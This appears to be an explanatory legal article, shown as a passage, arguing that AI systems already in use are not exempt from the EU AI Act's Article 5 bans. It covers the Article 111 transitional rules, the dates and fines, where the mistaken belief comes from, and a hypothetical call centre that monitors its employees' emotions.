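# Are AI systems already in use exempt from the EU AI Act's bans?

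## What does the AI Act ban, and since when?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 5 bans a short list of AI practices, and most of those bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. They also cover AI systems sold or installed before that date. The Act's transitional rules, in Article 111, exempt some older systems from other duties but not from the bans. According to a law firm's summary of the official guidance, republished on the legal-commentary site Mondaq, Article 5 applies to every AI system in the EU, whether it was sold, installed or used before or after 2 February 2025.

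### The tiers of the Act

An EU regulation directly binds people, companies and public bodies in every member state, without national legislation. The AI Act also applies to suppliers outside the EU who sell into it. It does not cover military, defence and national-security systems, systems built solely for scientific research, or people who use AI privately. Article 2 sets these limits and contains no exclusion based on a system's age, according to AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an online archive's plain-text copy of the 2024 law. It does exclude free and open-source systems, but not if they fall under Article 5.

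For everyone else, the Act's requirements depend on the level of risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes the risk tiers in its answers to common questions about the Act. The highest tier consists of the practices prohibited by Article 5, which testing and paperwork cannot make lawful.

The next tier is high-risk AI systems, which the Act permits but sets detailed requirements for. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, where its failure would endanger people. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. Software that filters job applications is a typical example. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets standards for data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy,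 among other things.

The Act sets transparency duties for some AI systems. People talking to a chatbot must be told that it is a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems. The remaining systems, which are the majority according to the Commission, face no additional obligations, except that providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI. General-purpose AI models, the large models on which many different systems run, have a separate chapter of rules.

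According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the use of a high-risk system can be a prohibited practice if it meets all the conditions of one of the bans. A system that is exempt from the high-risk category under Article 6 can also still be prohibited under Article 5. So even if an owner has established that a system is high-risk, and perhaps old enough to qualify for some relief, its use may still be unlawful.

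### Practices, not technologies

Article 5 bans certain uses of AI rather than any technique. Much the same face-matching software, for example, could be used in three ways that the Act treats differently. According to the European Commission, the Act does not regulate a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face. Police may search recorded footage for a person under investigation if they have prior authorisation. They may not run the same kind of matching on a live camera feed in a public square unless a narrow exception applies.

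Each ban also has several conditions and applies only to a practice that meets all of them. For instance, software that infers emotions from a face is banned in an office or a school, but elsewhere it is generally classed as high-risk and subject to a duty to inform the people exposed to it.

Article 5 contained eight bans when it began to apply. The letters below match those in Article 5(1), and the examples come from the Bundesnetzagentur.

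- (a) Manipulating or deceiving people so that they make a harmful decision they would not otherwise have made. Example: a chatbot that promotes self-harm to its users.
- (b) Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way. Example: a toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges.
- (c) Social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. Example: a welfare agency that estimates the likelihood of benefit fraud from ethnic origin or skin colour.
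- (d) Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits. Example: police who forecast criminal behaviour from facial features.
- (e) Building or enlarging a facial recognition database by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV footage. Example: a tool that collects several billion faces from social media.
- (f) Inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Example: a call centre that tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice analysis.
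- (g) Sorting individuals by their biometric data (bodily features such as the face) to infer their race, their politics, their religion or philosophy, whether they belong to a trade union, or their sexual orientation or sex life. Example: a social media platform that guesses users' sexual orientation from their photos in order to target advertising.
- (h) Identifying people remotely and in real time, by their biometric data, in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. Example: police cameras with facial recognition that look for wanted people in a shopping mall.

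Point (h) usually concerns live facial recognition, though its wording is broad enough to cover other biometric methods, such as recognising people by their walk. This ban has the most detailed exceptions. Police may use such a system where strictly necessary to search for missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must also allow the use, so the shopping-mall cameras could be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except in an emergency, when police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours.

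The Commission illustrates the exception in point (f) with a system that monitors a pilot's tiredness. But the Bundesnetzagentur, following the Commission's own guidelines, does not count fatigue as an emotion, so on its reading the system would not need the exception. The ban does not cover the system on either reading.

The EU added two more bans through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and below as the 2026 amendment. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have conditions about purpose and safeguards. The legislators cited the spread of "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, as a reason for acting.

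The new bans sit between the old ones, as points (ba) and (bb). Many published lists still lack them, including the Bundesnetzagentur's overview, which has eight entries. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 do not cover them either, as the *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, state. The list may well grow again, since the Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list needs amending.

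### Who must obey, and what they must not do

The Act distinguishes between providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not anyone pays. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission gives the example of a firm that develops a CV-screening tool (the provider) and a bank that uses it (the deployer). A bank that built such a tool and used it on its own applicants would be both.

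"Placing on the market" means making an AI system available in the EU for the first time. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Commission's guidelines, any means of supply counts, including online access, a download, or a copy built into a physical product. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use in the EU, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use. This includes software that a company writes for itself and never sells.

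Placing a system on the market and putting it into service are first-time events, while use is ongoing. The Act does not define "use", but according to the Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines take it to include use or deployment at any point in a system's lifecycle after it has been placed on the market or put into service. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the term authoritatively, but the ordinary meaning of "use" supports the same reading.

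Seven of the eight original bans, points (a) to (g), and the two new ones each cover placing on the market, putting into service and use. Point (h) bans only the use of live biometric identification by or for the police. A company can therefore sell such a system without breaching point (h), but it will have to meet the high-risk requirements once they apply.

All ten bans cover use, so they apply to an employer who uses a system today to read the emotions of staff, even if it was installed in 2023. If the Act banned only placing on the market and putting into service, the belief that older systems are exempt would be much more plausible, because a system installed in 2023 had already been placed on the market and put into service before any ban applied.

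### The dates

Article 113 of the Act sets when each part applies, and the 2026 amendment changed some of it. The table follows the amended wording, which the unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu publishes as a single text in *Article 113*.

| Date | What happens | Where Article 113 provides for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | Opening sentence |
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans apply, along with the Act's definitions | Point (a) |
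| 2 August 2025 | Fines for breaching the bans become available | Point (b), which covers the chapter on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act applies generally, including the transparency duties | Second sentence |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans apply | Exception within point (a) |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements apply to the uses listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) | Point (c)(i) |
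| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements apply to AI in regulated products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) | Point (c)(ii) |

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but nobody had to obey its bans until six months later. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), the cover document to its guidelines, describes the bans as "directly applicable as from 2 February 2025". For the next six months they were binding, but there were no fines under the Act for breaking them. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, therefore dates their enforceability from 2 August 2025.

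The dates in the last two rows of the table have changed. The European Union amended the Act to postpone the high-risk requirements by sixteen months for Annex III uses and by a year for regulated products, because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise compliance were late. The amendment did not change the date of the original bans.

### The maximum fine

A breach of Article 5 carries the highest fines in the Act. According to the European Commission, the maximum is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes 500 million euros, so a group with a turnover of 2 billion euros could be fined up to 140 million. For most other breaches, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3%.

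For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is instead the lower of the two figures. A firm with a turnover of 10 million euros could owe at most 700,000 euros. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size of company up, but only for lesser infringements. A small mid-cap that breaches Article 5 still faces the higher figure.

Public bodies are subject to separate rules on fines. The EU's own institutions can be fined up to 1.5 million euros for a prohibited practice, under Article 100 in AGORA's copy of the Act. Each member state decides whether and how far its national and local authorities can be fined, so a police force that breaks the ban on live facial recognition might risk a fine in some countries but not in others.

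## What do the transitional rules say about older systems?

The transitional rules are in Article 111 of the AI Act. Each of its four paragraphs gives a different group of older systems or models relief from some of the Act's duties, but none postpones the bans in Article 5. The table is based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which includes both the 2024 and the amended wording of paragraph 2.

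| Paragraph | Who gets relief | From what | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators of AI components in the EU's large border, visa and police databases, if the components predate 2 August 2027 | The Act, except Article 5 | 31 December 2030 |
| 2 | Operators of other high-risk systems that predate the high-risk requirements | The Act, except Article 5 | A significant change in design; for systems intended for public authorities, 2 August 2030 at the latest |
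| 3 | Providers of general-purpose AI models that predate 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers | 2 August 2027 |
| 4 | Providers of generative AI systems that predate 2 August 2026 | The duty to mark output as AI-generated | 2 December 2026 (now expired) |

Through the 2026 amendment, the European Union replaced paragraph 2 and added paragraph 4. Paragraphs 1 and 3 still have their 2024 wording.

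### High-risk systems in general

Paragraph 2 affects the most owners because it covers hiring software, credit scoring and the other high-risk uses outside the EU's own databases. The Act applies to operators of these older systems only if the system's design changes significantly after a cut-off date. For private users, this relief has no end date. A bank that installed a CV-screening tool in 2025 and never changed its design could still use it in 2040 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

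The 2024 text set the cut-off at 2 August 2026. The amended text sets it at the date when Chapter III, which covers high-risk systems, begins to apply. This wording is slightly imprecise, because the chapter's rules on notified bodies, which certify some products, have applied since August 2025. The legislators almost certainly meant the dates for the high-risk requirements, which are December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for regulated products. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in spring 2027 will therefore count as an older system, which it would not have done under the 2024 text.

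Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The amendment delayed the start of the high-risk requirements but not this deadline, so for Annex III uses the extra time to comply has shrunk from four years to two years and eight months.

Article 111 does not define a significant change in design, but Recital 177 equates it in substance with a "substantial modification". (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles but cannot override the articles with them.) The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to older systems, because most of them never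 went through a conformity assessment under the Act.

### Later copies of an older system

The 2026 amendment also addresses copies of the same system. EU product law normally treats each unit of a product as placed on the market separately. Under that approach, a vendor who sold one copy of a hiring tool in 2026 and another in 2028 would have supplied one older system and one new one.

Under Recital 39 of the amendment, if at least one unit of a type and model was lawfully on the market or in service before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model share its transitional relief as long as the design stays the same. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the rule in the same terms. After a significant change, the provider must meet all the high-risk requirements, including the conformity assessment.

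According to the recital, vendors may go on supplying such units "without any additional obligations, requirements or the need for additional certification". This rule applies only for the purposes of Article 111(2), which does not affect Article 5, so a vendor of emotion recognition software for offices cannot rely on it to avoid the bans. The bans still follow the usual unit-by-unit approach, so each new copy that the vendor supplies for use on office staff can be a new breach. The recital also requires the first unit to have reached the market lawfully, so a vendor who launched a product in breach of a ban cannot rely on the recital for later units.

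### Databases, models and marking

Paragraph 1 concerns the large IT systems listed in Annex X of the Act. They include the Visa Information System; the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to share alerts; and Eurodac, the fingerprint database for asylum applicants. Operators have until 31 December 2030 to make older AI components of these databases comply with the Act. In the meantime, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account whenever it evaluates one of the databases or amends the law behind it.

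Paragraph 3 covers providers of general-purpose AI models. Their duties, such as documenting the model, began on 2 August 2025, but a provider whose model was already on the market by then has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Paragraph 4 covers only the duty in Article 50(2) of the Act, which requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of older ones had four more months. The four-month period was a late compromise, according to Cuatrecasas. The Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had wanted six months, and the European Parliament three. The extra time ran out on 2 December 2026, the day the two new bans began to apply, as Jarovsky (2026) pointed out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect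 Today*.

### "Without prejudice to the application of Article 5"

Paragraphs 1 and 2 both open with the phrase "without prejudice to", and paragraph 2 did so before the amendment too. In EU legislation, this phrase means that the rule which follows leaves the named provision, here Article 5, unaffected. Article 5 therefore applies to older systems as if paragraphs 1 and 2 did not exist.

The opening words are necessary because the rest of each paragraph refers to "this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including the bans in Article 5. Under paragraph 2, the Regulation applies to older high-risk systems only after a significant change in design. Paragraph 1 allows until the end of 2030 for compliance. Without the opening words, both paragraphs, read literally, would suspend the bans along with the Act's other requirements.

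Emotion recognition, which is high-risk in general but banned at work, shows how this would matter in practice. Suppose a call centre has used it since 2023 to track its employees' anger. Its lawyers could argue that the Act does not apply because the system belongs to a high-risk category, predates the cut-off and has not changed in design. Those premises would all be correct, and the argument would fail only because of the opening words of paragraph 2.

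Systems that decide who is entitled to public benefits are also generally high-risk, but prohibited if they involve unlawful social scoring, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). A welfare agency with an older system of this kind has until 2 August 2030 to meet the high-risk requirements, but it has had to obey the ban on social scoring since 2 February 2025.

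Paragraphs 3 and 4 do not mention Article 5, but that omission does not exempt older models or older generative systems from the bans. Paragraph 4 postpones compliance only with Article 50(2), so it does not affect Article 5.

Paragraph 3 refers to "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" without naming a chapter, but it concerns providers of models, while the bans in Article 5 concern AI systems. A model becomes part of an AI system when someone builds a product around it, such as a chatbot with a user interface. A company that develops a model and also runs a chatbot on it may use the extra time for its duties as a model provider, but the chatbot is an AI system and must comply with Article 5. In its guidelines, the Commission applies the bans to general-purpose systems as well as to those with one specific purpose, and expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to build in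 safeguards against harmful manipulation.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 do not cover an older system that is neither high-risk nor part of one of the EU databases. The bans clearly apply to such a system even without the words "without prejudice", because no transitional rule suggests otherwise.

### The two new bans

The opening words of paragraph 2 preserve Article 5 "as referred to in Article 113, third paragraph, point (a)", which sets the starting dates of the bans. In 2024, point (a) gave only one date, 2 February 2025. The 2026 amendment added 2 December 2026 for the two new bans, so the cross-reference now covers both dates. Paragraph 1 refers to the same point in a slightly older citation style.

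Point (a) provides that Article 5 applies from 2 February 2025 "with the exception of" the new bans. This exception concerns only the starting date, and the same sentence sets a different one for the new bans. One could argue that the exception removes them from the cross-reference altogether, but the legislators rewrote Article 111(2) and point (a) of Article 113 in the same amendment, and could easily have added a sentence sparing older systems from the new bans if they had wanted to.

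Paragraph 4 gave older generative systems extra time to label their output, and many of those systems can produce realistic images of people. The amendment contains no equivalent for the new bans. Everyone had the same notice, a little over four months from publication on 24 July 2026. The new bans therefore apply equally to an image generator launched in May 2026 and one launched in 2027. When the bans took effect, the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* described the Act as now applying to AI systems that generate such content.

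### Why the bans came early and the relief exists

Recital 177 justifies the relief for older high-risk systems by the need for legal certainty, time to adapt and market continuity, so that organisations can keep using systems they already have. It justifies the 2030 deadlines for the EU databases and public authorities by public accountability. The recitals of the 2026 amendment similarly cite providers' need for time and the need to avoid disrupting the market. The recitals give different reasons for the early bans.

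These are reasons to exempt a lawful product from new paperwork and testing, but poor reasons to let someone continue a practice that the legislators regard as unacceptable. Recital 177 is meant to avoid disruption such as a bank having to stop using a CV-screening tool because the tool's documentation is incomplete. The ban on monitoring employees' emotions, however, is meant to make employers stop doing it.

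*Recital 179*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains why the bans apply eighteen months before the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. The legislators chose the earlier date because of the "unacceptable risk" of certain uses of AI, knowing that the supervisory authorities and the fines would not be ready. They expected the bans to have their full effect only later, but to influence other proceedings in the meantime, "such as in civil law".

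According to the Commission's guidelines, in the first six months after the bans took effect on 2 February 2025, people affected by a prohibited practice could already rely on the bans in national courts and ask for an interim injunction, a temporary court order to stop the practice. This remedy would have been of little use if the bans had covered only systems launched after that date, since most systems in use then were older.

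### Does this make the bans retroactive?

The best argument against applying the bans to older systems is that a law should not apply to earlier conduct. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids convicting people for acts that were not crimes at the time, and the wider principle of legal certainty generally protects people who relied on the law as it stood. An employer who bought emotion recognition software in 2023 and the vendor who sold it did not break the AI Act. If the Act later makes the software unusable for its purpose, it seems to penalise a lawful purchase.

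But a ban on use from a given date does not penalise anything done before that date. Suppose the employer ran the software every working day from 2023 until the end of 2025. Its use up to 1 February 2025 did not breach the AI Act, so no authority can fine it under the Act for those days. The breach consists of the use from 2 February 2025 onwards, when the employer could have switched the software off. Likewise, if the vendor completed the sale in 2023, that sale was not a prohibited placing on the market and did not become one in 2025.

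Under EU law, a new rule does not normally change the legal consequences of completed events, but it can apply at once to the future effects of a situation that began under the old law. The 2026 amendment also distinguishes continuing infringements from completed ones. It gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for certain AI systems, five years to act against an infringement, but if the infringement is continuing, the five years begin only on the day it stops.

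The employer could still object that it spent money on the software. That objection is partly reasonable, but it justifies a period of notice rather than a permanent exemption. The legislators gave notice by publishing the Act in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, more than six months before the original bans applied.

The Commission's guidelines recommend interpreting the bans narrowly because breaches carry high fines, but this does not exempt older systems, since Article 5 contains no condition about age to interpret. A narrow interpretation can help an owner dispute whether a practice meets the conditions of a ban, for instance whether a particular signal counts as an emotion.

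### What the Commission's guidelines say

According to paragraph 430 of the guidelines, in the version of 4 February 2025, the bans apply "in principle" to all AI systems, whether they reached the market or entered service before or after 2 February 2025. A footnote cites Article 111(1) and (2) as the legal basis and describes the relief there as a "grandfathering clause", a rule that lets existing things continue under the old law. The footnote adds that this clause does not affect the application of Article 5.

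*Boundaries Of AI* (Carette, 2026), the law-firm summary on Mondaq, omits "in principle" and so sounds a little firmer than the original. The difference probably has no practical effect, because the guidelines list no exception for older systems and the footnote relies on the wording of the Act.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding. The EU Court of Justice, whose interpretation is final, could disagree with the Commission about many things in Article 5, such as how broadly to read "use" or where manipulation begins. It has much less room to disagree about older systems, because the Commission's view rests on the opening words of Article 111(1) and (2). The Court would have to give those words no effect to exempt an older high-risk system from the bans.

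Paragraph 430 predates the 2026 amendment and mentions only 2 February 2025. The Commission has drafted separate guidelines for the two new bans. These are open for public consultation until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report.

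## Where does the belief come from?

The belief that a system installed before 2 February 2025 may continue a prohibited practice does not appear explicitly in any known article, compliance guide or official page. The closest published statements are from writers who remark more broadly that older systems need not comply with the AI Act, without mentioning the bans.

The clearest example is *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), a news article from April 2026, when the EU was still negotiating the 2026 amendment. Soares writes that, under Article 111, systems that reach the market before the new deadlines "do not need to comply" unless someone significantly modifies them. The article is about high-risk systems, and the statement is broadly right for the high-risk requirements. But Soares does not mention that the bans still apply to those systems, although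 the article also covers the plan to ban nudification apps. Shadow AI Watch, an anonymous website, has almost the same sentence and the same example of a hiring system.

Other organisations made clear in February 2025 that the bans covered existing systems. The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote in *Prohibited practices and AI literacy requirements of EU AI Act now applicable* (2025) that banned systems "already exist" and "are no longer permitted". DLA Piper's *EU AI Act’s Ban on Prohibited Practices Takes Effect* (2025) describes a duty on providers and deployers to "cease" supplying or using them, which implies that some were already doing so. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2025) wrote that the Act now prohibited, at least in part, some systems already being trialled or in everyday use.

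So correct advice was easy to find. Nobody has measured how many people believe the opposite or traced where they got the idea. The explanations below are likely but unproven.

### A true rule with its limits left out

Most commentary on older systems concerns the relief for high-risk systems, which is unusually generous. *The AI Act*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, calls it a "temporal loophole". It argues that EU product-safety law normally also sets a later date by which non-compliant products must leave the market. Article 111(2) has only a cut-off date, so an unchanged system in private hands may never have to comply. The article gives the bans' starting date near the top but does not explain that the bans also apply to these older systems.

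The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte advises companies on how to keep the relief, for example by documenting a system's design before the cut-off date. The main explanation in its *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems* is correctly limited to high-risk systems. That limit is missing from a sentence in the conclusion, where systems "already in use may, in principle, continue to be operated" if their original design stays substantially the same. The context still makes the meaning clear, but someone who saw only that sentence, in a slide or an email, could conclude that the bans don't apply to systems already in use.

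The same article lists workplace emotion recognition among the high-risk uses relevant to private companies. SRD warns in one sentence that many biometric systems may also be prohibited and need a separate legal assessment. An employer that missed this warning could reasonably conclude that its emotion recognition software qualified for the special regime and could stay in use.

The claim that existing systems are exempt leaves out two limits of the actual rule. The exemption covers only high-risk systems, and it does not extend to the bans. Some lawyers dispute the first limit. Bitkom's *Umsetzungsleitfaden zur KI-Verordnung* (2024), a guide to the Act from Germany's digital industry association, presents an argument that the exemption should cover all older systems. The reasoning is that if the Act spares older high-risk systems, which it regulates more strictly, it should spare less risky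 ones all the more.

The IT-Planungsrat, which coordinates IT policy between Germany's federal and state governments, rejects this argument. Its *Prüfschema für die Übergangsregeln der KI-VO* (2025) says the wording of Article 111(2) is clearly limited to high-risk systems. The purpose of the relief also weakens Bitkom's argument, since less risky systems have lighter duties, and complying with those should not seriously disrupt the market. The 2026 amendment supports the IT-Planungsrat's view because it gave older generative systems four extra months to start marking their output, which would have been pointless if those systems were already exempt.

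But even if Bitkom were right, the bans would still apply, because the relief it wants to extend is subject to Article 5. Bitkom accepts this in the next paragraph of its guide, where it warns companies that they may not engage in prohibited practices from 2 February 2025, even if the system is already on the market.

Careful writers sometimes omit the second limit, which is the one that matters for the belief. In an explanatory note to its test scheme, the IT-Planungsrat describes older high-risk systems as unregulated by the Act. The IT-Planungsrat finds it somewhat odd that less risky systems must meet transparency duties while these have no duties at all. Its description is too broad because the note doesn't mention the Article 5 exception.

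DATUREX's *Art. 111 AI Act*, a German data-protection firm's online copy of the article, opens with an AI-generated summary that ends, "Legacy systems are protected within a staggered rollout." The article itself begins directly below with the words "Without prejudice to the application of Article 5".

The common term "grandfathering" may add to the confusion, since it suggests that anything that existed before a law can continue unchanged. SRD uses it for high-risk systems, and Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* uses it for general-purpose models, although providers of those models only get a later deadline. The Commission's guidelines also use the term, but make an exception for the bans.

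The mistake is to assume that a system exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements is exempt from the whole Act.

### The order of the official answers

In the *Frequently Asked Questions* on its AI Act Service Desk website, the European Commission addresses whether the Act will apply to systems already on the market. It is right about the bans, but mentions them last.

The Commission begins by explaining that the Act "does not automatically apply to all AI systems" that were on the market before it began to apply. Obligations depend on the category of system and on whether someone significantly modifies it. The Commission then gives a later date or a condition for each of the EU databases, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. It adds only in the final sentence that Article 5 applies to all AI systems, regardless of when they were placed on the market.

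Because of this order, a bank checking its CV-screening tool may stop reading too soon, at the passage on high-risk systems in the middle of the answer. The opening sentence, which says that the Act does not automatically apply to *all* older systems, is also easy to misread. It means that some of the Act's rules do not apply to some older systems, but a reader may think that none of the rules apply to any of them. The Commission's guidelines use the safer order, with the bans in the main text and the relief in a footnote.

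The Service Desk answer also gives the wrong deadline for older high-risk systems used by public authorities. It gives 31 December 2030, but the correct date is 2 August 2030, as the amended text of Article 111 on euaiact.com shows. The later date applies to the EU databases, and the Commission has probably mixed the two up. The error was already there in October 2025 and remained on 25 August 2026, a month after the amendment took effect, although the Commission had by then updated the timeline elsewhere on the page. The answer also still used the old high-risk cut-off of 2 August 2026 and left out the new relief for generative systems.

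The wrong date is a hint about how such answers spread. Soares and Shadow AI Watch also give 31 December 2030 as the deadline for public authorities. They may have made the mistake independently, since two deadlines in the same year are easy to confuse. But if they took the date from the Service Desk, directly or through someone else, then the Service Desk's error spread without its correct final sentence about the bans.

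The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a less complete answer in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The entry on transitional periods lists the relief for databases, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but omits that the bans in Article 5 apply regardless. It also omits the 2030 deadline for public authorities. A separate entry gives 2 February 2025 as the start of the bans, but does not specify whether they cover older systems. The regulator has updated the page since the 2026 amendment took effect, but the entry on transitional periods still has the old dates.

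That entry also describes the relief as belonging to "deployers" of high-risk systems, possibly because of a translation error. According to the IT-Planungsrat, the German text of Article 111(2) mentioned only deployers until a correction in October 2025 extended it to all operators, including providers. For over a year, then, German employers could read the relief as a rule only for users of installed systems. The error did not affect the bans.

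None of these answers supports an exemption from the bans. The Commission rules out an exemption, and the Bundesnetzagentur does not address it. Readers go wrong when they treat a list of rules that start later for older systems as a complete list of the rules that apply to those systems.

### The 2021 draft

The belief would have had a better basis in the European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021). Its transitional rules, in Article 83, lacked the words that now preserve the bans. Under paragraph 2, "this Regulation" would have applied to older high-risk systems only after their design or intended purpose changed significantly. Paragraph 1 would have excluded older components of the EU databases on similar terms, without the final Act's 2030 deadline.

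The draft had four bans, including one on live facial recognition by police, but it also classed remote biometric identification as high-risk. So a police force that had installed such a system before the Act applied could have argued that the whole Regulation, including the ban, did not apply to the system until it changed. A court might have rejected that argument, but the wording supported it. Even on that reading, the exemption would not have covered older systems that were neither high-risk nor part of an EU database.

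Under Article 85 of the draft, the bans would have applied two years after the Act entered into force, along with most other rules, and the article on penalties would have applied a year before them. In the final Act, the bans apply first and the fines follow six months later.

The legislators added the reservation for Article 5 between April 2021 and the Act's adoption in June 2024. Its present wording cannot be older than the decision to start the bans early, because it refers to the provision that sets their early date.

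Recital 177 of the final Act still explains the relief for high-risk systems in nearly the same words as the draft's Article 83(2), and without the reservation. Hogan Lovells, writing after the Act's publication, describes the trigger as a change in design "or intended purpose", a phrase that appears in the draft and the recital but not in the final Article 111(2). The difference hardly matters in that case, but it shows how older wording can get into commentary on the final law. Neither the draft nor the recital is the operative rule, so anyone who relied on them for the bans would get the wrong answer. There is no direct evidence that people have done so, which makes this a weaker explanation than the law-firm articles or the official answers.

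### Late fines and a partial postponement

For the first six months after the bans began, nobody could be fined under the Act for breaching them. An owner who kept a prohibited system running through the spring of 2025 and heard nothing from any authority might have concluded that the system was allowed.

Official timelines can strengthen that impression. The European Commission's answer on the Act's timetable says that "the enforcement of AI Act will start" on 2 August 2026. This is partly defensible, because the right to complain to a market surveillance authority dates from that day, according to Zenner's list of the tasks that the Act gives to member states (*The AI Act*, 2024). But the rules on penalties had applied for a year by then. In the 2024 text, 2 August 2026 was also the cut-off for a high-risk system to qualify as old. Readers can easily merge this cut-off with the supposed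 start of enforcement and conclude that the Act exempts every system installed before August 2026.

People who draw that conclusion confuse the date the bans took effect with the date fines for breaching them began. The bans were already binding during the months without fines.

The 2026 amendment then brought many headlines about delay. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* is typical in putting the postponement first. Other commentators evidently expected readers to overestimate what had been delayed. DLA Piper wrote, "This is not a suspension of the AI Act", and listed the prohibited practices among the parts that remained in place. In the trade press, FinTech Global published a similar correction, *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*. These corrections suggest but do not prove that the misunderstanding was common.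 Most of the headlines were accurate about which rules had been delayed.

Before the amendment passed, there was some uncertainty about what it would postpone. SRD Rechtsanwälte reported a discussion about whether the postponement might affect only certain penalties while the high-risk requirements started on time. Few people outside the field would have followed such details, and it would be natural to summarize months of argument about deadlines as "the AI Act has been delayed."

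The summary is wrong about the bans, because the legislators kept the start date of the eight original bans and added two more. Even if the summary were right, it would not support the belief, because postponing a ban delays it for every system, whereas an exemption would spare older systems even after the ban applied to newer ones.

The postponement also makes the supposed exemption harder to defend. A system for an Annex III use now counts as older if it reaches the market before 2 December 2027, nearly three years after the original bans began. If the relief for older systems covered the bans, a vendor could launch a new emotion recognition product for offices in the summer of 2027 and lawfully keep it in use as long as its design stayed the same.

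## What do the bans require of a system that was already running?

Anyone using an AI system for a prohibited practice must stop when the ban begins to apply, and anyone supplying a system for that practice must stop supplying it. Nobody has to delete the software, because Article 5 does not ban possessing it. An owner can often keep using an older system by changing what it does or whom it analyses.

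How much has to stop depends on what counts as "use", which the European Commission's guidelines interpret broadly to include building a system into a larger product or process and misusing it, even in ways the provider could not have foreseen. Under this interpretation, an employer that uses an AI system to read its employees' emotions breaches the ban even if the vendor's terms forbid that use. The Commission also wants providers and deployers to keep checking a system throughout its life.

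The four examples below are hypothetical.

### A call centre that monitors its employees

Since 2023, a call centre has used software that infers its employees' anger from their voices. The AI Act did not forbid this before 2 February 2025, although data protection or employment law may have. From that day, the call centre had to stop unless it had a medical or safety reason. The duty falls on the company as deployer, not on the supervisors who read the results. The company keeps this duty even if it hires a contractor to run the software.

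A call centre is unlikely to have such a reason, because the European Commission interprets the exception narrowly. It takes therapeutic use to mean the use of certified medical devices, and safety to mean protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. Software that looks for burnout, depression or general stress among employees remains prohibited. An employer could measure stress in someone who operates dangerous machinery, but could not use the data to judge that person's work.

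The Commission allows emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the human resources department never sees the results and the results cannot affect the employee's assessment or promotion. Relying on this is risky for a call centre, because Article 5(1)(f) makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, and a court could decide that training is neither.

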